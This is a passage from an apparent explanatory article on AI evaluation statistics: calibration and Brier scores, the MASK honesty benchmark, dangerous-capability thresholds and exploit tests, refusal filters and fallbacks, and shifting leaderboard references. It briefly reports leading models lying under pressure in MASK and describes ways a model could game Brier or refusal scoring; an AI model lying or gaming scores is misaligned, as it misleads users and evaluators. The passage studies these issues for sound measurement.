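Wrong answer keys also raise measured calibration error. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* says an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated the finding. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but 30% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong key. Its measured accuracy would be 63% and its calibration error 27 points.

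HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, still asks models to state their confidence. Artificial Analysis runs it with the official prompt but reports only accuracy, overall and for the reasoning and knowledge halves. Leaving out calibration is common. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

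### A perfect calibration error without any self-knowledge

If a model assigns every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy on the test, its calibration error is zero, because all the answers fall into one group whose accuracy equals that confidence.

Compare two models that each get 60 of 100 answers right. One states 60% every time. The other states 90% for half its answers, of which 40 are right, and 50% for the rest, of which 20 are right:

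| | Always 60% | 90% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The overconfident model is more useful because a user who checked only the answers it gave with 50% confidence would find 30 of the 40 mistakes, while checking half of the other model's answers would find about 20.

Resolution and AUROC both detect this difference. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so it stays the same if a model inflates them all by the same amount. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider it less useful for deployment, where users read the numbers themselves. Their objection is fair when someone has to act on a stated 90%. However, recalibration can often fix inflated confidences but not a poor ordering. AUROC is safer than resolution for comparing tests of different difficulty, though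 it becomes noisy when a model gets only a handful of answers right.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, split equally between spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling particular words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered all the questions three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was right. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

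The study compares every score with 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%:

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. The volunteer scored 0.105, which is no real difference given that the models' scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind both older Gemini 2.5 models.

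Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe as performing worse than the random baseline. For most of the five, that is too harsh. The baseline belongs to a guesser who is right 25% of the time, while these models were right 55% to 69% of the time. The suitable reference is each model's own accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Always stating own accuracy | Skill score |
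|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
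| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Only Flash-Lite scored clearly worse than it would have by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. Opus 4.1 fell short of the study's baseline even though its confidence contained some useful information. The two leaders also differ in their skill scores. Gemini reached 0.103 largely by getting more answers right, and Opus largely because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

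Part of a high skill score here may come from recognising the type of question. The volunteer got 88% right in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word recall and 28% on unknowable facts. (These average 66%, so they don't match the published overall accuracy of 70.5%.) Using each category's rate as the confidence for every question in it would give a Brier score of about 0.157 and a skill score of 0.30. This is the pooling effect again, but recognising that a fact is unknowable is one of the abilities the test was designed to measure. The volunteer's actual Brier score of 0.105 also reflects some ability to judge individual questions within a category.

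The treatment of refusals is a weakness. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal or unreadable response as a random answer with 25% confidence. They rightly argue that leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. But a refusal then has an expected score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 expected for a model that has 60% confidence in its answer and reports it accurately. Refusing would improve the expected score on every question where the model's confidence is between 25% and 75%. There is no evidence that any model refused deliberately to improve its score, and most refusals on word-recall questions concerned copyright. Still, refusals were common enough to matter, with GPT-5 Nano refusing 18.7% of the time.

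A Brier score for a model's confidence in its own answer also gives no incentive to pick the right one. A model could choose an option that it knows is wrong, state 0%, and get a perfect score. Publishing accuracy beside the Brier score, as this study does, would expose that trick. Zhang and colleagues describe a training reward from earlier work that removes the incentive altogether. It gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that has a probability q of being right and honestly says so can expect

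q − q(1 − q) = q²

This rises with q, so the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and state the true confidence. Scored the same way, a refusal would get 0.25² = 0.0625, which is never better than giving an answer with more than a 25% chance of being right.

### Lying and being wrong

MASK, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, tries to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. One prompt pressures the model to mislead, for instance by having it speak for a company that the truth would embarrass. Other prompts contain neutral questions about the same fact, worded in several ways, and if the replies agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, even if the belief is false. It counts a model that avoids the question or has no consistent belief as neither lying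 nor honest.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all prompts on which the model lied, so evasion counts as much as telling the truth. Two models with the same score can therefore behave quite differently:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lied | 30% | 30% |
| Told the truth | 40% | 10% |
| Evaded or had no consistent belief | 30% | 60% |
| Honesty score | 70% | 70% |
| Lies as a share of lies and honest statements | 43% | 75% |

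The last row is a normalised lying rate, which better measures how often a model lies when it commits to an answer. It also keeps a weak model from looking honest just because it has few consistent beliefs to contradict. The raw rate is better for estimating how often users would hear a lie under these conditions.

MASK scores accuracy separately, by comparing a model's beliefs with the facts. The 2025 study found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure despite doing well on truthfulness tests. Some of this is arguably role-play rather than deception, since a model asked to play a spokesperson may treat the request as fiction.

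Adjusting for base rates cannot convert a lying rate into a hallucination rate, because the two count different events. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, AA-Omniscience would count a wrong answer and MASK would count an honest one. If the same model says "Canberra" because a prompt pushed it to, its answer is correct but is a lie by MASK's definition. The rates also have different denominators. AA-Omniscience divides by the questions a model failed to answer correctly, after encouraging it to admit ignorance, while MASK divides by prompts written to tempt models into lying.

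## Dangerous-capability scores

Unlike MASK, which measures the answers a model tends to give, dangerous-capability tests measure what it is capable of doing, such as planning the production of a virus or turning a software bug into a working attack. The results usually help determine whether the model has passed a fixed threshold beyond which its developer must add safeguards or withhold it.

Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose expertise a team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 treated the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

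### Correcting for guessing

Many of these tests are multiple choice, so a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. The usual correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is the accuracy expected from random guessing. On a four-option test chance is 25%, so an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20%. On a two-option test, a model needs 60% to get the same corrected score. The formula is a skill score with random guessing as the reference.

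WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge with four-option questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it with 4,157 expert-written questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, because the test is public. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives raw scores for four models on two parts of the test. The corrected columns apply the formula:

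| | Chemistry | Corrected | Biology | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | 68.7% | 86.4% | 81.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | 64.4% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% | 54.5% | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| CWM | 64.6% | 52.8% | 78.1% | 70.8% |

The correction changes little within one test. It widens every gap and every margin of error by a third, so CWM's margin of error in chemistry grows from 4.5 points to 6. The correction is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, or a multiple-choice test with one where models write their own answers.

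The correction for guessing assumes that a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Accuracy is then K + (1 − K) × chance, so K = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). But real models have partial knowledge. If a model could rule out two wrong options on every four-option question and guessed between the other two, it would score 50%. The correction would then give K = 1/3, even though the model didn't know any of the answers outright.

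An evaluator can also assume the wrong chance rate. *BEAKER* (2026), a benchmark on chemistry laboratories, has 300 image questions, of which 56 have two options, 27 have three and 217 have four. Random guessing gets 30.42% of them right on average. An evaluator who assumed a chance rate of 25% would conclude that a random guesser knew 7% of the answers.

Carelessly written questions can let a model that doesn't know the answers score above chance. If always picking the longest option gets 35% right, a model that scores 65% has a corrected score of 46% with that rule as the baseline, compared with 53% with random guessing as the baseline. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of AI judges, found defects in its own questions by checking what a rule with no understanding would score, and recommends publishing that figure before any model's result.

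### Novices, experts and the size of the panel

Random guessing is a low bar, because someone planning an attack can already read textbooks and search the web. An evaluator can instead put zero at the score of novices, and full marks at the score of experts:

normalised score = (score − zero mark) / (full mark − zero mark)

Suppose a model gets 70% on a four-option test on which novices with internet access get 40% and experts get 75%:

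| Zero mark | Full mark | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, 25% | All answers right | 60% |
| Chance, 25% | Experts, 75% | 90% |
| Novices, 40% | Experts, 75% | 86% |
| Novices, 40% | All answers right | 50% |

The right reference points for a score depend on the threat. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, so a score of zero should represent what they can do without the model. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, and matching an average expert is weak evidence that it can. Trials in which novices work with and without the model would measure its help more directly, but they are expensive. Anthropic ran none for Opus 5 because it judged that the model didn't go beyond Claude Mythos 5.

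Experts can also score so low that they make a poor full mark. On VCT, a virology test with images, Anthropic's expert baseline is 22.1% and Opus 5 scored 59%. With zero as the zero mark, the normalised score is 267%. Opus 5 clearly beats those experts at those questions, but that isn't evidence that it is nearly three times as useful as a virologist in a laboratory. (The experts would be below chance on an ordinary four-option test. VCT requires picking every correct statement from a list, so lucky guesses are much rarer.)

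The size of the human panel matters too. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics test models on an RNA design task that 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology also took. The participants had two to three hours, and each model made eight attempts with a two-hour limit on tool use. Anthropic set one threshold at the participants' 75th percentile and another at the best participant's score. Opus 5's average score passed the first threshold on both parts of the task, predicting how well given sequences work and designing new ones.

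With 57 people, sampling error alone could place the measured 75th percentile anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the wider population. The best participant's score, meanwhile, tends to rise as the panel grows. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten people will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 57 will be 2.3 above it. If the mean counts as zero and the best participant's score as full marks, a model one standard deviation above the human mean would score about 65% against a panel of ten and 43% against a panel of 57. A small panel therefore makes the same model look more dangerous.

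### Zero successes

On the hardest tasks, many models never succeed. A model with a true success rate s fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − s)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 attempts, the limit is 2.95%. That isn't reassuring for an attack that someone can easily retry, because a model with a 2.95% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts.

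ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 recent bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each bug under each of two conditions, or 410 attempts per model. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, Opus 4.8 produced 2 and Sonnet 5 produced none. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.7% for its average success rate on these particular bugs. For new bugs the limit could be as high as 7%, because the ten attempts at each bug may all fail for the same reason and in the worst case count as a single attempt, which reduces n to 41.

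A skill score adds no information here. Sonnet 5's score relative to Mythos 5 is zero whether its true success rate is 0% or 0.7%, and the ratio would be undefined if Sonnet 5 were the reference.

Partial progress is more informative than pass rates alone. ExploitBench awards 16 flags for intermediate steps, from triggering the bug to taking full control. When prompted to keep trying, Sonnet 5 captured 31% of the available flags, Opus 4.8 captured 40% and Opus 5 captured 70%. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated network attack called Doing Life, no model had completed the attack, so every pass rate was zero, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23.

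*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare events with fewer samples. The method generates many responses at once and periodically shifts computation to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the failure of interest, by copying them. It uses signals from the model's internal state to choose which ones to copy. Each copy carries only part of the original's weight, so the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. On safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

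Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break a rare event into a sequence of more common steps. If one sample in ten reaches the first step, and one in ten of the samples at each step reaches the next, the probability of reaching the sixth is one in a million. Their method gets from one step to the next by searching the model's internal activations instead of its text inputs.

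They also had to decide how to score the estimates, which brings back the problem of rare events and the Brier score. If the true probability is one in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10^−10. A relative measure called the Itakura–Saito loss avoids this:

loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4 and one ten times too low gets 6.7, which is sensible if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and some methods often return zero. Parulekar and Liu's version stays finite at zero, remains proper, and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates. Their own estimation method did best in two of three models when the two errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do best when underestimates were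 penalized more.

These experiments estimated how often transformers with one, two or four layers produce a particular token. An agent that spends hours on an exploit is far more complicated, and each attempt takes much more compute. An evaluator could perhaps create similar intermediate stages by restarting agents from saved milestones, provided that a restarted agent behaves like one that reached the milestone by itself.

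### The Claude Fable 5 testing problem

A model can also score zero on a task because it refused to try. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, outside testers whose API requests were flagged got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback, which passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps the fallback was automatic, and testers had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered.

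Testers treated fallback answers in three ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) included them, recorded them on about 8% of tasks, and ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9. Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback answers and another that counted refusals as failures. *Agents' Last Exam* is a test of long professional tasks that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 industry experts. Its team separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed by itself.

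Vals AI did the same double scoring for the next model in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. The table includes both models, and the entries marked with an asterisk follow from the published figures:

| Test | Model | With fallback answers | Refusals as failures | Untouched tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89% to 100%* |
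| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | 22.0% | 15% to 19%* | 22.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5%* |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8%* |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th when its refusals were counted as wrong instead of being replaced with a fallback model's answers. The fallback model must have supplied 37.6 points of the blended score, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It got 55.6% right, so it refused at most 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore at least 89%. The same scoring change lowered the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average can hide the problem.

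On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the other 67, or 41.8%. This is nearly four times its score when refusals count as failures.

The reported figures for Agents' Last Exam are not quite consistent. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of tasks, and the tasks that went to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. But the composite score of 22.0% is possible only if those tasks made up about 15% of the total. Counting refusals as failures would lower Fable 5's score to 15% if it refused 35% of tasks, or to 19% if it refused 15%. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Fable 5 both on all the tasks (24.0%) and on those that were not sent to Opus 4.8 (23.8%).

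Refusals also interfere with the correction for guessing. Applied to 55.6% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options, the formula gives 41%. That is too low, because it subtracts credit for lucky guesses on questions that Fable 5 never answered. The version for tests with omitted answers is

corrected score = share right − share wrong / (number of options − 1)

If Fable 5 refused 40% of the questions, it got about 4% wrong, and its corrected score is 54%.

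### Refusals as missing data

Dropping the refused tasks distorts a dangerous-capability score because they aren't a random sample, and the missing answers are the ones that matter most. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* covers 10,552 runs on biology tasks. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused work on pathogens but never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

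Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, handle refusals well. Their benchmark has three levels of life-science research tasks, and for each level they report Fable 5's score on the tasks it answered alongside the share of tasks answered: 83.3 with 63.3% coverage, 83.8 with 56.9% and 76.1 with 9.1%. The third-level score would have beaten the leading score of 72.8, from GPT-6 Astra, but it comes from only two of 22 tasks. They left Fable 5 unranked and created a separate entry that replaced its refusals with Opus 5's recorded results. That combination scored 74.9 overall, slightly below Opus 5's own 75.6.

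Some evaluators count every refusal as a wrong answer. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, does so to keep the denominator the same for every model and to stop models from raising their accuracy by skipping hard questions. This is fair for a licensing exam, but on a test of weapons knowledge it would understate what a capable model with a strict filter knows.

*JudgeSense* instead reports worst-case bounds alongside the score on answered items, like the range for InjecAgent's unreadable outputs. For Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, the bounds are 10.7% and 85.1%. This range is too wide to rank the model, but it shows how little the test reveals about what Fable 5.1 can do without its filters.

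The blended score describes what a member of the public can obtain with the fallback turned on. Counting refusals as failures describes the same product without a fallback. Neither score is suitable for deciding whether the underlying model has crossed a threshold, because an attacker might get past the filters or steal the model, so the developer has to test without filters for that purpose. Anthropic's biological tests of Opus 5 included a version with its harmlessness training removed, and Anthropic reported the highest score from any version to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do.

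Changing a model's filters can also change its score, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and released it again with a new classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score on the software engineering test APEX-SWE then fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Refusal rates can also depend on the software that runs the model. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks on one benchmark with one agent program and 16.8% with another.

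### Relative scores and absolute thresholds

Normalising helps people compare scores across suites. Opus 5's 59% on VCT is well above the expert average of 22.1%, but it looks mediocre beside WMDP biology scores of around 80%. Normalising doesn't change threshold decisions as long as the scores set as zero and full marks stay fixed. For example, a 70% threshold on a four-option test becomes 60% after correcting for guessing, and the same models pass.

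The trouble starts when the reference can move, as AILuminate's can. Suppose that a model is dangerous above 65% on some test and that an evaluator reports its score as a share of the best competitor's:

| | Model | Best competitor | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| Second year | 68% | 85% | 80% |

The relative score fell in the year when the model crossed the threshold.

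Relative scores are still defensible, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If equally capable models are already available, releasing another one adds little risk.

But this argument concerns the risk added by one release, and small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the model before it, each change looks small, but the tenth release is 63% more capable than the original model. Like AILuminate's grades, the comparison also can't show whether the whole group is already past the threshold.

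Anthropic's thresholds are absolute, but its case that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2 rested partly on a comparison with Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model, largely because of a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17, unranked, in one run and none in another. Three runs are not much evidence that Opus 5 is weaker. The argument also depends on Anthropic's earlier judgement that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, which the comparison can't check.

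Human baselines stop being useful once models have passed them. Anthropic used to rely on a set of AI research tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't greatly speed up research. Opus 5 beats the top human marks on all but two, so Anthropic no longer relies on them for this decision. A normalised score of 150% on such a task would not show how close the model is to replacing a research team.

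For a threshold decision, the raw score and its margin of error are more useful than any rescaled score. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 threshold for notable capability, and could easily have scored below it on a repeat of the test.

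## Comparing scores over time

Two test scores taken months apart may differ by chance, or because the model, the test items, the grader that judges the responses, or the reference used to calculate the score has changed. A trend line shows progress in models only if the test items, grader, and reference stayed fixed or someone corrected for changes in them.

Scores listed under the same model name can come from different systems. Claude Fable 5 lost about 10 points on a software engineering test after Anthropic gave it a new filter. Comparisons can also mislead when the reference changes, since an unchanged chatbot's AILuminate grade falls when the reference systems improve.

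A score can depend far more on the questions than on the model. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), seven language models answered forecasting questions. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in their Brier scores, and differences between models for only 0.5%. Averaging over many questions reduces the variance from questions but not the variance from models. If each model answered its own random set of questions, it would take about 170 questions per model (85.2/0.5) to bring the variance from question selection down to the variance between models. The 0.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from only seven models.

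### A harder set of questions

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, after removing the saturated questions, which nearly every model gets right. Most models have a lower net score on the new version. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the change in questions, not to any decline in the models.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and declines the other 100. The evaluator then removes 300 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly:

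| | Original test | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 57% |
| Net score | 50 | 29 |
| Hallucination rate | 67% | 67% |

If the removed questions made up a share r of the test, and the net score is written as a fraction, then

new net score = (old net score − r) / (1 − r)

This has the same form as the correction for guessing, and it also widens the gaps between models. With r = 0.3, a 10-point lead becomes a 14-point lead, even though the leader hasn't improved relative to the other model. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so removing questions a model got right doesn't change it. It is therefore the safest of the three measures to compare across the revision for models that got nearly all the removed questions right.

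Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 on the original version in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 67 on version 1.1. Since the new version is harder for most models, the 54-point difference probably understates the improvement.

Test questions can also get easier without anyone editing them, if they leak into training data. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' net scores on its public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Leaks would have raised the public scores, so there is no sign that leaks had inflated the results when version 1.1 came out.

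Readers can't tell from a version number which part of a test changed. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of computer tasks, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated graders.

### A robot-safety leaderboard with two graders

VLA-Arena, whose tasks the FailBank study used, ranks models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Each model gets a success rate and a safety cost, and readers take a lower cost to mean safer behaviour. In July 2026 the project rewrote the code that calculates the cost and labelled the revision a "non-breaking change". *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) showed that the revision can reverse the order of two models.

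The old code's check for fallen objects compared each object's position at the end of a task with a stored starting position that was often wrong. In one group of tasks, the stored position was about 7 cm too high, so an object that had never moved seemed to have dropped. In another group, the stored orientation came from an earlier random placement. The old code also ran the check only when the robot completed its task, so the models that succeeded most often received the most false penalties.

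Jiang tested both versions of the code on a robot that never moved. The old version flagged teapots as fallen in 1,352 of 1,560 trials and static objects in all 1,950. The new version flagged nothing in 5,720 trials. Jiang then recorded two models, π0 and SmolVLA, on tasks with moving obstacles, and scored the same recordings with both versions:

| | Episodes | Success rate | Cost, old code | Cost, new code |
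|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 500 | 89.4% | 6.36 | 1.08 |
| SmolVLA | 600 | 36.0% | 3.92 | 15.3 |

π0 looks more dangerous under the old code, but SmolVLA looks far more dangerous under the new code, even though the robots' movements are identical. Under the old code, π0 had the higher average cost only because it succeeded much more often. Its cost per successful episode was lower, at 7.1 against SmolVLA's 10.2. Without the penalty for fallen objects, the old costs differ by 0.15, which is within sampling error.

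To check the explanation, Jiang predicted the false penalties on the next difficulty level before collecting any data, using the motionless-robot results and each model's number of successes. The actual penalties for three models were 2% to 7% above the predictions.

The new code hasn't been proven to measure safety either. Nearly all of the new gap comes from failed episodes, in which SmolVLA's gripper touched obstacles much more, so the cost now rises with failure instead of success. Jiang doesn't treat either order as a safety ranking.

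Most of the published scores seem to predate the fix. On one group of tasks, a quirk of the old code makes the cost exactly ten times the success rate, and 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries fit that pattern. This doesn't prove that the old code produced those 26, but it can't have produced the other four. A ranking of all 30 therefore probably reflects differences in the grading code as well as in the robots.

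Jiang makes four proposals:

- Publish a version card that records the exact grading code, the simulator version, the starting conditions and the random seeds.
- Keep a log of every episode and every safety check, so that others can re-score old runs under new rules.
- Run the motionless-robot test whenever the grading code changes.
- Report the cost of successful and failed episodes separately.

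The logs would help most with tracking scores over time, because re-scoring a stored run takes far fewer resources than repeating it. For a language model, the equivalent is storing every response.

### Repairs, from strongest to weakest

The best fix is to re-run the old models on the new test, so that the same items, grader and reference apply to every model. The model in the AA-Omniscience example scored 50 on the original test and 29 on the revised one. Suppose its successor scores 40 on the revised test. The published scores fall from 50 to 40, but re-running the old model shows that the revision lowered its score by 21 points and that the successor scores 11 points higher on the same test.

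Re-running an old model requires it to be available and unchanged. Companies withdraw models, and they can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested a way to detect such changes by comparing a hosted model's answers to 500 questions with answers on file. Their method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

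If the old model is no longer available, an evaluator can compare the two models on the questions that both answered. This is easy after a revision that only removes questions, because anyone who kept the old results for each question can recompute old models' scores on the remaining questions without rerunning any models. If the grading has changed, the evaluator must also re-grade the stored responses.

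When a test needs new questions every year, its designers can carry a fixed set of anchor items from one version to the next. Suppose that each version has 100 anchors and 400 other questions:

| | 2025 model on the 2025 test | 2026 model on the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 60% | 75% |
| Other questions | 70% | 55% |
| Total | 68% | 59% |

The total fell, but the 2026 model did better on the questions that both models answered, so its new questions were evidently harder. This comparison uses only 100 questions, so its margin of error is larger than the full test's. Anchors also stop working if they leak or become saturated, and they have to cover the same kinds of request as the rest of the test. Private anchors with a wide range of difficulty would last longest.

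Adjusting for difficulty is the weakest repair, but it works when two models have few or no questions in common.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench asks language models and people for the probabilities of future events. It issues 500 new questions every two weeks, half from prediction markets and half from data series such as share prices, so models released a year apart may have answered entirely different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that this made the raw Brier scores impossible to compare fairly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula for the replacement:

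adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For the other questions, a statistical model splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question.

Suppose that the average difficulty of all the questions is 0.10:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
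| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Average difficulty of its questions | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The later model's raw score is twice as high, but it did 0.01 better than expected given the difficulty of its questions, while the earlier model did 0.02 worse. For market questions, the adjusted score is the difference from a reference forecast plus a constant.

Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench's team validated the method in simulations. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

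The constant causes trouble over time. ForecastBench's human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who made their predictions once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have resolved since, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty to this and converts the sum to a scale on which higher is better:

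Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

Between April and August 2026 the average difficulty of ForecastBench's market questions rose by 36.9%, from about 0.0561 to 0.0769. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points, although none of their forecasts had changed:

April: 100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3

August: 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

Rankings of the market scores on any one day are unaffected, because everyone gets the same constant. But comparing scores from different dates can mislead. In August, a system built by the company Cassi AI scored 76.6, which was one point ahead of the superforecasters' August score but 3.7 points behind their April score. Dominus recommends quoting the difference from the market, −0.0173, which doesn't drift.

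ForecastBench adopted the index as its headline measure in March 2026. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds found that this change alone moved the projected date for models to match superforecasters from March to May 2027. The date moved because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, even though the data and the ranking were the same. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had probably caught up by July 2026, well before either projected date but within both confidence intervals.

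The institute cautions that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so they can be compared only through intermediate models. Errors can build up along such a chain. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* therefore calls comparisons of leaderboard scores approximate and compares its own methods on shared questions.

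The adjustment also slightly favours forecasters who get hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question is 0.03 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.02 higher. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.03, so the forecaster's adjusted score improves by about 0.01 without any difference in skill. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would barely change their result, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

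### Item response theory

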